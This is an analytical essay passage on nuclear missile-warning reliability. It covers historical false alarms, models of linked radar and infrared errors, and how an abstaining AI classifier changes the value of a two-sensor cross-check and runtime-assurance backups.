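A separate line to a sensor doesn't help if the sensor is the source of the error. Borning writes that when the Thule radar picked up the Moon in 1960, the warning system reported a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Anyone who had telephoned Thule to check would have heard about the same echoes. Infrared satellite data could have contradicted the radar, but the United States had no infrared satellite in service for missile warning. The case shows why a second kind of sensor was worth having, but it didn't test one.

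In October 1979, the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, falsely reported a submarine-launched missile. The site would have confirmed the report, because its own radar had generated it. The satellites were by then in place to provide an independent check, but Hart and Goldwater do not record whether the absence of a plume settled the matter. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the Pentagon woke Odom with the news, and he wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

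In the Soviet alarm of 1983, a satellite wrongly reported an attack by five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm before radar could have contradicted the satellite, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. Radar, an independent check, never supported the satellite's report, but it could only confirm a judgement Petrov had already made.

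These two alarms show that officers can check a radar warning against satellite data faster than they can check a satellite warning against radar. If a radar reports a missile that does not exist, the satellites have normally had time to detect a launch, and officers can consult their data at once. If a satellite reports a false launch, officers have to wait for the radar, as they would if a classifier in the infrared chain abstained.

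### How often did officers need the check?

NORAD supplied annual conference counts for Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
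| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats and six Threat Assessment Conferences, or about one Threat Assessment Conference for every 170 conferences on possible threats. By 1983 they were evaluating a possible threat about five times a week. Routine conferences covered harmless events and changes to the sensors.

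The middle column includes real launches that turned out not to threaten North America, so it is not a count of false alarms. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet testing and new criteria for calling a conference. The figures also don't record which sensor prompted each conference or what ended it. Officers could dismiss many events from the missile's direction alone, so they may have needed a second sensor far fewer than 999 times.

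The six more serious conferences also had varied causes. Hart and Goldwater explain the four from 1979 and 1980: a radar error, the November test data, the Soviet launch from the Kuril Islands, and the failed chip. GAO counts the 6 June repeat as a fifth, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, places it below that level. Marsh states that in every case the sensor site had no indication of a launch. That fits the test data and the failed chip, which were processing errors, but it can't be right for the Mount Hebo radar, which generated the false report, or for the Soviet missiles, which were real.

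The zeros after 1980 do not show that the errors had stopped. Marsh notes that NORAD had changed its procedure and would probably end the process earlier if the sensor site did not confirm a report. In 1985, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found that false events were continuing. Computer and communications faults are especially hard to count. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that such equipment might send false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

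The counts are even less informative about missed confirmations. There was no attack to detect, so they cannot show how often one type of sensor would have failed to confirm a correct report from the other. Soviet test launches could have provided some evidence, but Marsh's table does not record how many each type of sensor detected.

Marsh explains that NORAD's commander reported high confidence when more than one family of sensors confirmed a threat. Assuming that the two families' errors were independent, she calculated that matching false alarms from both would be extremely rare. In November 1979 and June 1980, however, the errors arose in equipment that served both families.

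Because radar and infrared sensors rely on different physics, one could reveal the other's errors, provided that it reported in time. A separate route to the sensors' own data protected against errors in NORAD's processing. The radar chain could still serve as a check on a classifier that handled only infrared data. But if the classifier ran in NORAD's shared computers, where the faults of 1979 and 1980 arose, officers could expose its errors only with sensor data that it had not processed.

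## How much protection do two sensors give if their errors are linked?

Marsh's finding that matching false alarms would be extremely rare rested on independence, which allows an analyst to multiply small probabilities. Take the infrared channel, meaning the satellites and all the processing that turns their signals into a report. Suppose it wrongly reports an attack in 1 of every 1,000 ambiguous events, and suppose the radar channel has the same error rate. If the two err independently, radar will wrongly support 1 in 1,000 of the infrared channel's false reports. A false confirmation, in which both channels report an attack that isn't happening, then occurs once in a million ambiguous events. (The 1 in 1,000 is a round number for easy arithmetic, because the real error rates are not public.)

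The two sensors' errors are independent if a false report from one does not change the probability of a false report from the other. Radar and infrared rely on different physics, which makes independence more plausible but does not guarantee it, and even a small departure from independence has a large effect on how much protection the two sensors give.

### A small share of common causes

Reliability engineers have a simple description of linked failures called the beta-factor model. It is one of several methods that Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, list for a field in which the nuclear industry has led since the 1970s. The model divides each channel's errors into two groups. A share b comes from causes that make both channels fail together, and the rest arise separately. If each channel errs with probability p, then:

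probability that both err = b × p + ((1 − b) × p)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second chance coincidences. With p = 0.001 and b = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001, so false confirmations occur about once in 10,000 events, a hundred times as often as under independence. With b = 0.01, they occur about once in 91,000 events, still 11 times as often. If one error in a thousand has a shared cause, the rate is twice that under independence.

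When b is well above p, adding the second channel cuts false reports by a factor of about 1/b, or about ten at b = 0.1, however accurate the channels are. Making each channel ten times more accurate would reduce false confirmations a hundredfold if their errors were independent, but only tenfold at b = 0.1.

Linked errors also make a confirmation weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 ambiguous events is a real attack and that each channel detects 95 per cent of real attacks. When both channels report an attack, the probability that it is real is about 90 per cent if their errors are independent, but about 8 per cent if b = 0.1. Officers would see the same two reports in either case and could not tell from them which figure applied.

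The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always defeats both channels, and it does not specify that cause. The test data of 1979 and the failed chip of 1980 nearly fit that assumption, because they arose in equipment that handled both satellite and radar reports.

### What it costs to require both

The two-sensor test also misses more real attacks than a single channel does. If each channel misses 5 per cent of real attacks and the misses are independent, both channels report only 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent. The other 9.75 per cent are missed confirmations, in which at least one channel fails to report a real attack. If a report from either channel were enough, the system would miss only the 0.25 per cent of attacks that neither channel reports. But it would then raise a false alarm in about 1 of every 500 ambiguous events, twice the rate of a single channel.

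| Rule | False reports of an attack | Real attacks that fail the test |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Both required, independent errors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.75% |
| Both required, b = 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 9.3% |
| Either is enough, independent errors | 1 in 500 | 0.25% |
| Either is enough, b = 0.1 | 1 in 530 | 0.7% |

The 5 per cent is also invented. The true figure should be far lower for an attack with hundreds of missiles, and could be higher for a single missile on an unusual path.

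When the rule requires both channels to confirm an attack, a link between their misses slightly reduces missed confirmations, from 9.75 to 9.3 per cent, because the channels more often miss the same attacks. Linked errors do harm almost entirely by increasing false confirmations. An engineer who tested the pair only against real launches could therefore see slightly better performance than expected and never notice the extra false confirmations.

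Designers can reduce the number of missed attacks by making each channel more sensitive. Suppose this lowers each channel's misses from 5 to 1 per cent but raises its false reports from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the errors are independent, the pair misses about 2 per cent of attacks and gives a false confirmation once in 10,000 events. If b = 0.1, the pair gives a false confirmation about once in 925 events, which is slightly worse than a single channel at the original setting. Two sensitive channels are therefore a reasonable substitute for two strict ones only if there is good reason to believe that b is small.

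Commanders can also change the confirmation rule while the sensors stay the same. The *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites the analyst Bruce Blair's account of Cold War practice. Blair says NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared, radar and strategic intelligence, and had high confidence in an attack if any two indicated one. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so one sensor would be enough. NORAD also considered treating an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as a sign of attack. If Blair is right, the rule moved from requiring both sensors towards accepting either one when tension was highest. Using the table's figures, this would have raised the false alarm rate from 1 in a million to 1 in 500.

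### When some events are hard for both channels

Radar and infrared errors can coincide even if the two channels share no equipment and nothing breaks. Suppose that 99 per cent of ambiguous events are easy, with an error rate of 0.001 in each channel, and 1 per cent are hard, with an error rate of 0.1. The channels err independently within each class. Each channel's average error rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.00199. Squaring that average gives a predicted rate of about one false confirmation in 253,000 events.

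The true rate is the sum of the contributions from easy and hard events. Easy events contribute 0.99 × 0.001², or about 0.000001, and hard events contribute 0.01 × 0.1², or 0.0001. The total is about 1 in 10,000, some 25 times the rate calculated from the averages. Hard events make up 1 per cent of the cases but produce 99 per cent of the false confirmations. If the infrared channel has just made an error, there is an even chance that the event is a hard one, so the probability that radar is also wrong rises from 0.2 per cent to about 5 per cent.

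Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the general result for computer programs. They imagined the whole population of programs that people might write to one specification. An input's difficulty is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. Two programs drawn at random from the population fail together on a given input with a probability equal to its difficulty squared. Averaging over all the inputs that the programs will meet gives:

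probability that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance measures how unevenly the difficulty is spread. It is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and programmers who never communicate will still write programs that tend to fail together. In the two-class example, the square of the average is 0.000004 and the variance is 0.000097, so almost all the joint failures come from the unevenness.

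That result assumes that both programs come from the same population, so that what is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, removed the assumption by letting two development methods have different difficulties for the same input. The variance then gives way to the covariance, which measures whether the two difficulties rise and fall together:

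probability that both fail = (average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B) + covariance

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, the pair can achieve what Littlewood and Miller call "better than independent failure behavior".

Infrared and radar are natural candidates for confirming each other's warnings, because sunlit clouds mislead only infrared sensors and the Moon's echo misleads only radar. Suppose 1 per cent of events are still hard to classify with each sensor, but not necessarily the same 1 per cent. The rate of false confirmations then depends on how much the two sets of hard events overlap.

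| Share of each channel's hard events that are also hard for the other | False confirmations |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 9,900 |
| Half | 1 in 19,000 |
| One tenth | 1 in 78,000 |
| None | 1 in 336,000 |

If the two sensors' errors were independent, the rate of false confirmation would be 1 in 253,000. If no phenomenon confuses both sensors, the pair does only about a quarter better than that, but an overlap of one tenth makes false confirmations more than three times as frequent as with independent errors. A few phenomena that confuse both sensors, such as a rocket stage that glows as it falls, can therefore outweigh the benefit of all the phenomena that confuse only one.

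It is uncertain how much of this benefit occurs in practice. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment, but it calls the case "rather a contrived one". The paper also says that having channels measure different physical quantities is a good way to reduce links between the sensors' physical failures, but does not guarantee independence between design faults in the processing. Two teams may misunderstand the same rare situation even if one works with infrared and the other with radar. The paper calls for positive evidence before anyone claims that failures from such faults are only weakly linked.

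### Twenty-seven programs that judged radar echoes

The best-known test of independence in software used a problem close to missile warning. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students to write programs for a simple anti-missile system that would read simulated radar echoes, decide whether they came from a threat and, if so, signal for the launch of an interceptor. They were examining N-version programming, in which several separately written programs process the same input and a majority vote decides the output. Some advocates had argued that, with voting, each program could be less reliable than a program used alone would need to be. Making two warning channels more sensitive involves the same trade-off.

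Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Every student received a different set, because a shared set might have removed faults that the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

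Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, while the test statistic Knight and Leveson published implies about 126 such cases if failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and the same Irvine program failed in all of them. The Irvine program failed in 936 of the million cases, so about 0.3 joint failures would be expected by chance.

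In their published counts, a single program failed on average in about 700 cases per million, and an average pair failed together in about 13. Adding a second program therefore cut failures about 54-fold, compared with nearly 2,000-fold if the programs had failed independently. The 54-fold reduction corresponds to a b of about 0.02 in the beta-factor model. Pairs varied widely, and many never failed together.

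Some of the shared faults were ordinary misunderstandings. The programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of those possibilities. One of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles rather than the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes it go wrong in borderline cases. A clearer specification would not have prevented either fault.

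Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They called the programming process casual, the tests inadequate and the problem too small. They also pointed to their own later study, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' studies that published failure rates. They added that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The critics' study had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict.

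The strongest support for the reply comes from a NASA-led project, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 cases. According to Knight and Leveson, it also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, and its team included John Kelly, one of the critics. Such experiments were once rare because every extra program was expensive, but language models have made programs cheap enough for people to try again, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes.

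Another objection was that two programs can fail on the same input but give different wrong answers, which a vote would expose. This can't happen in a warning system with only two verdicts, because if there is no attack and both channels are wrong, both must be reporting one. However, most of the 241 results were intermediate steps, so the programs will have agreed on a wrong launch decision less often than they failed together.

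The experiment cannot give a value of b for infrared and radar because all 27 programs received identical data. The two warning channels start from different measurements, which should weaken the link between their errors. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested and did not reject N-version programming in general. For missile warning, their result counts against the narrower claim that using separate teams is enough to make two channels' processing errors independent.

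### How often would two false alarms overlap?

False alarms must also coincide in time to defeat the two-sensor test. *Overlapping False Alarms*, a chapter by Illinois State University mathematician Linn Sennott in the same volume as Borning's paper, estimates how often they would. In her model, the test fails if a radar false alarm arrives before officers have resolved the latest satellite false alarm. The satellite alarm has to come first because a satellite would detect a real missile before radar did.

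She assumed that officers need 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm, halfway between a reported minimum of one minute and a known case of six. If the satellites produce 100 false alarms a year, officers spend 350 minutes a year with one unresolved, or about 0.07 per cent of the time. If the radars also produce 100 false alarms a year at random moments, an average of 0.07 a year will fall within those minutes, or one every 15 years.

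| Satellite false alarms a year | Radar false alarms a year | Expected years until an overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,500 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 100 | 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 15 |
| 200 | 200 | 3.8 |

Doubling one rate halves the wait, and doubling both cuts it to a quarter. The rates are assumptions, because Sennott had only NORAD's total of 1,152 conferences on possible threats from 1977 to 1984, an average of 144 a year, and counted them all as false alarms.

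Her figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because any radar alarm within the 3.5 minutes counts as a failure of the test, even if it concerns a different ocean from the satellite alarm. If only 1 overlap in 100 looked like the same attack, the wait would be 1,500 years instead of 15. But the short window suits a submarine-launched missile better than an intercontinental one, whose radar report should arrive at least five minutes after the satellite's. If officers kept a satellite alarm open for ten minutes to wait for radar, the 15 years would shrink to about five.

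Assuming independence, by contrast, makes the estimate of matched false alarms too low. Sennott acknowledged that false alarms which cluster together would overlap more often. If just 1 in 100 of the satellites' 100 annual false alarms had a cause that also produced a radar alarm, those shared causes alone would produce one matched pair a year, 15 times as many as chance would. The historical record is evidence against a link that strong. None of the six Threat Assessment Conferences from 1977 to 1983 is known to have begun with a satellite and a radar both misreading the same event. Either the satellites gave far fewer than 100 false alarms a year or the linked fraction, b, was well below 0.01. This record is poor evidence about a future system whose channels share something new, such as a trained model.

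Sennott also contributed to a much more alarming estimate. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded that under a launch-on-warning policy, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. That estimate depends on the launch policy as well as the sensors.

### Why the record cannot settle the size of the link

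More data would help, but collecting enough would take too long. Littlewood and colleagues give the standard calculation for a system that has never failed. To be 99 per cent confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, an engineer needs about 4,600 uses without a failure, and showing a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many. Showing that false confirmations occur no more than once in a million ambiguous events would therefore take about 4.6 million such events without one. At the 1983 rate of 255 conferences on possible threats a year, that would take about 18,000 years. Even showing a rate of 1 in 10,000, the rate at b = 0.1, would take 180 years. If none of the 999 conferences from 1977 to 1983 involved a false confirmation, the same calculation supports only a rate below about 1 in 217.

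Multiplying the two channels' separate error rates avoids the wait, but it assumes the errors are independent, which is the point in question. Butler and Finelli made this point about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. At very high levels of reliability, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli found the informal arguments for it too weak to treat it as an axiom.

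Engineers can still adjust their estimate of b without measuring it, by checking the design for shared parts and looking for phenomena that confuse both sensors. They can also test both channels on simulated events, which are far more plentiful than real ones, but a simulator includes only the phenomena its developers thought of.

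## What changes when the cross-check receives only the cases a classifier declined?

The error rates calculated so far are averages over all ambiguous events, but a fallback receives only the events that a classifier declined to judge, which may be much harder for the sensors than the rest. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, points out that an abstention rate alone does not show what happens to the declined cases. In missile warning, that depends partly on where the classifier is placed, because its placement determines what evidence officers have left when it abstains.

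### Three places for the classifier

A designer could put the classifier in the infrared channel, to filter the satellites' signals before they reach the crew who release reports. When it abstains, the crew receive an unresolved heat source. They can examine the same data themselves or compare them with another satellite's view, and the radar channel is unaffected. But the classifier abstained because the infrared data were ambiguous or unfamiliar, so the infrared half of the cross-check begins with weak evidence, and most of the new evidence has to come from radar minutes later.

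Alternatively, each channel could have its own classifier. If each abstains on 5 per cent of events and their abstentions are independent, both abstain on 1 event in 400. If the same events cause both to abstain, that could rise to 1 in 20. When only one abstains, officers have the other's verdict and one set of unjudged data, but when both do, they have to interpret raw radar and infrared data without any verdict. Using the same software in both channels would make joint abstention more likely. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, faults common to every identical copy are the main common-cause concern in the digital controls of nuclear plants.

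A single classifier that uses both infrared and radar data cannot give a two-sensor verdict until radar has a track, so it may abstain late. One of its most likely reasons for abstaining is that the sensors conflict, for example when infrared shows a plume but radar has no track. Officers who then check whether infrared and radar agree will repeat a comparison that has already failed. They can still look for a fault in either sensor if the system has kept the two sets of data separate. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes a similar concern about China, where interest in fusing data from different sensors and optimism about using AI to recognise false alarms could undermine dual phenomenology.

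### Why the declined events are harder

In the earlier example, 1 per cent of events were hard. Each channel gave a false report in 1 in 10 hard events and 1 in 1,000 easy ones. The cross-check gave a false confirmation about once in 9,900 events when it was applied to every event.

If a classifier abstains on exactly the hard events, both channels are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100, of the events that reach the fallback. This rate is about a hundred times the overall average. The sensors have not changed, but the classifier has removed the easy events that kept the average low.

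A real classifier would separate hard events from easy ones imperfectly. If it abstained on 80 per cent of the hard events and 5 per cent of the easy ones, hard events would make up about 14 per cent of the fallback's cases. The fallback's false-confirmation rate would be about 1 in 720, still 14 times the average across all events.

Radar and infrared sensors rely on different physics, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The next table assumes that an infrared classifier abstains on exactly the events that are hard for infrared, and varies how many of those events are also hard for radar.

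| Share of declined events also hard for radar | False confirmations among declined events | Compared with the pair's overall average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 100 | 99 times as frequent |
| Half | 1 in 200 | 97 times |
| One tenth | 1 in 920 | 85 times |
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 34 times |

Even if none of the declined events is hard for radar, the infrared channel gets one in ten of them wrong, so radar has to provide nearly all of the protection.

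Whether the whole system becomes less reliable depends on how it handles the easy events. The cross-check falsely confirms only one easy event in a million. If the classifier decides those events alone and is wrong once in 1,000, the system produces a false alarm about once in 920 events overall, nearly 11 times as often as when officers cross-check everything. To match the reliability of cross-checking everything, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of one in a million on the events it answers.

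Breast-cancer screening shows that referring uncertain cases can work well when the classifier has a lower standard to meet. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a program that decided the cases it was confident about and referred the rest to a radiologist. On about 83,000 exams from two German sites that had supplied no training data, the program alone found 84.6 per cent of the cancers, and a single radiologist found 87.2 per cent. Together they found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and cleared slightly more healthy women. The combination worked because the program outperformed radiologists on the cases it kept. A warning classifier would have to outperform two sensors on their easiest events, which is a much higher standard. The simulation also reused the radiologists'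 original decisions, so it could not show whether they would judge a case differently after a referral.

Improving a learned component can leave harder cases for an unchanged safeguard. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car driven by a neural network. A separate monitor without machine learning could brake in an emergency, using data from a laser sensor that the network did not use. They ran five versions of the network, saved at successive stages of training, through the same 2,400 scenarios. In normal traffic, crashes without the monitor fell from 0.95 per kilometre for the first version to 0.29 for the last. The share of those crashes that the monitor could prevent also fell, from 76 to 57 per cent, because the network had learned to avoid many of the hazards that the monitor handled well.

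In traffic with twice as many vehicles, the last version crashed 26 per cent less often than the second without the monitor, but 18 per cent more often when both had it. Terrosi and his co-authors used an immature simulated car and offer the result as proof that the effect can occur, without estimating how common it is. In missile warning, a better infrared classifier could likewise leave radar with harder cases, even though radar is a different sensor and works as well as before.

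### When the gap is in the training data

A classifier may also abstain on an event that is easy for both sensors. If a country launches a new missile with a brighter plume than any in the training data, the classifier may abstain because it was trained on nothing similar, even though the satellite registers a strong heat source and the radar tracks a solid body on a ballistic path. The fallback is then as reliable as on any other easy event, with a false-confirmation rate of one in a million in the example. If gaps in the training data were unrelated to how hard events are for the sensors, the fallback would keep its overall average rate of 1 in 9,900.

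This holds only if the rest of the infrared channel does not have the same gap as the classifier. Crews who identify plumes by comparing them with a library of known missiles may find that the library lacks the new missile too.

Knowing why the classifier abstained would therefore help officers. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguous data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from having too few similar examples. A common way to separate them is to train several models from different random starting points and compare their answers. If two models each give a missile a probability of 0.5, the match suggests that the data are ambiguous. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement suggests that the training data were not enough to determine the answer.

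The usual formula measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual models + disagreement between them

Both pairs have 1 bit of total uncertainty. In the pair that agrees, all of it is individual uncertainty. In the pair that disagrees, 0.29 bits are individual uncertainty and 0.71 bits come from disagreement.

The two parts are difficult to separate on real data. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied this formula to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every method, the two measures ranked images similarly, with a correlation of at least 0.78, where 1 means identical rankings. The paper estimated that the photographs themselves could account for a correlation of at most 0.45.

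Combining an ordinary confidence score with a test of how far an image lay from the training data worked better. The correlation between the two was only 0.15. However, the distance test was tuned on the same kind of image corruption used to evaluate it, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one level more severe.

Later results are mixed. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of methods on three sets of medical images. The measure that theory recommends for a task usually performed better on it, and groups of separately trained models gave the best results. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also reports separating the two kinds of uncertainty, using text data. But *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty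 Quantification* (2026) cites evidence that some common uncertainty scores predict errors little better than chance when questions are ambiguous.

None of these experiments used missile-warning data. Even if a classifier labeled every unfamiliar event correctly, the sensors could still have difficulty identifying those events. The glint that probably caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983 was new to the system's designers and also produced a misleading reading in its infrared sensor.

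### Four outcomes after an abstention

After an infrared classifier abstains, the crew can still report an attack on their own judgement, and radar may or may not confirm the report. The table gives the probability that the attack is real in each case, assuming that 1 in 1,000 declined events is a real attack and that each channel detects 95 per cent of real attacks. The false-report rates are the same as before, and the channels err independently within each class of event.

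| Outcome | Two-sensor test | Probability of attack, easy event | Probability of attack, hard event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared crew and radar both report an attack | Met | 99.9% | 8% |
| Infrared crew reports an attack; radar covers the path but detects nothing | Not met | 4.5% | 0.05% |
| Radar reports an attack; infrared crew judges the signal harmless | Not met | 4.5% | 0.05% |
| Infrared crew reports an attack; the missile would still be below the radar's horizon | Cannot be met yet | 49% | 0.9% |

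On a display that shows only the reports received, officers could not tell whether the radar had found nothing or could not yet detect the missile. In both cases they would have an infrared report and no radar report. But a radar with a clear view would detect 95 per cent of real missiles, so the lack of a report from it lowers the odds of an attack by a factor of about 20. If a missile would still be below the radar's horizon, there would be no radar report whether or not the attack was real, so the odds stay the same.

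Engineers who write tracking software make the same distinction. *Split Happens!* (2022) treats a missing detection as evidence that an object is outside the sensor's field of view. *Active Object Tracking using Context Estimation* (2019) assigns an empty reading different probabilities depending on whether the target is inside the field of view.

Commanders keep track of radar coverage with the colour ratings in Strategic Command's Instruction 534-16, but these are too coarse to show how much the lack of a radar detection should count against an attack. A green rating allows a gap of up to a quarter of the threat area. If a missile had a 1 in 4 chance of passing through such a gap, the lack of a detection would lower the odds of an attack by a factor of only about 3.5.

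The classifier could also make the lack of an infrared report ambiguous. If it abstains and nobody reports the abstention, officers at NORAD may assume that the satellites detected no heat. Suppose that the classifier abstains on 10 per cent of real attacks and 1 per cent of other events. An abstention then raises the odds of an attack tenfold, whereas an absence of heat lowers them by a factor of 20. Officers who mistook an abstention for an absence of heat would underestimate the odds by a factor of 200, so an abstention needs its own message.

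The message that a classifier has abstained may also affect the people who receive it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. A program advised on three possible causes. One version withheld its wrong predictions and told the clinician that it was deferring to them. On the questions where it deferred, clinicians who knew this missed 42 per cent of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31 per cent for clinicians working without AI. The rate of unnecessary treatment stayed at about 40 per cent.

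The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not an opinion, but some may still have read it as the absence of a diagnosis. An officer who made the same mistake would lean towards "no attack". Training might reduce the effect, since missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 among the others. The way a program announces its deferral can also change people's accuracy, as *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found in a wildlife conservation task.

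According to Hayes, Instruction 534-16 tells the staff who verify launches against forces in the field to provide a "worst case" scenario. Missile crews in the habit of providing a worst case might treat an abstention as a reason for alarm.

### Does the cross-check qualify as a backup?

Runtime assurance is a standard engineering method for using a component that engineers cannot fully verify. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller operates a machine until a monitor detects danger and switches control to a simpler, verified backup. *GURU* credits the idea to a 2001 paper by Sha. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to let the learned controller act only in conditions where its safety assumptions hold.

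*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the controller was a human pilot. A student flying an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet before an automatic backup system levelled the wings and pulled it up at less than 3,000 feet above the ground. If the classifier is the complex controller, as the pilot was, and the cross-check is the backup, the cross-check should be simpler than the classifier, verified separately, reached through a reliable switch and able to act in time.

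The two-sensor rule is simple because officers only check whether they have both reports. But producing those reports takes satellites, radars, ground stations and several command centres, so the whole backup is far more complex than one classifier. Simplicity matters in Simplex mainly because it makes verification easier, and a simple rule leaves most of this backup's complexity in place.

Separate verification is only partly possible. Hayes reports that Strategic Command certifies the infrared satellites' data, but certification does not show how often both channels are wrong about a declined event. In the example of imperfect sorting, the classifier declines 5.75 per cent of events, or about 15 a year at the 1983 rate of 255 conferences on possible threats. Engineers would need about 460 declined events without a false confirmation to be 99 per cent confident that the false-confirmation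 rate among such events is no more than 1 in 100. Collecting that many would take 31 years.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that engineers can sometimes skip verifying the backup in advance if software checks commands while the system is running. In one case study, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s flown by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands. Software can calculate whether a manoeuvre will end in a collision, but it has no comparable way to check whether an attack is real.

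The cross-check does have an advantage over a second copy of the classifier. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the idea to machine perception, notes that ordinary duplication remains vulnerable to linked faults, and that using different kinds of sensor reduces them.

The switch to the fallback is weaker than in the system that saved the F-16, which monitored the aircraft's flight and so did not depend on the pilot's awareness. An abstaining classifier relies on a confidence score that it calculates itself, so one flaw can corrupt both the classification and the decision to abstain.

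Separate monitors would help, but they would also reject more events. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a vision system for landing aircraft. Together, the monitors provided nearly the sum of their individual safety benefits, but the system was available less of the time. In missile warning, every additional rejection would send another event to the fallback.

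Whether the cross-check can be completed in time depends on the attack. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between having avoided an accident so far and being safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Similarly, the cross-check is too late to help after a certain point.

Radar should report an intercontinental missile before that point, but it leaves much less time to decide about a submarine-launched one, and perhaps no useful time for a low-flying glide vehicle. A classifier that waited for more data before abstaining could use up some of the time left to decide.

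A Simplex switch triggers an action that makes the machine safe, whereas switching to the cross-check only produces another assessment. Winnefeld's delayed response is closer to a safe action. The president would order submarine missiles, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles to strike a few hours later, and could cancel the order before then. If the attack was real and had killed the president, the strike would go ahead. The delay would give officers hours to resolve an event that neither the classifier nor the sensors had settled. Winnefeld acknowledges one remaining danger, that a false warning could lead to an order nobody is then able to recall, but he considers this extremely unlikely.

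### Errors that never reach the fallback

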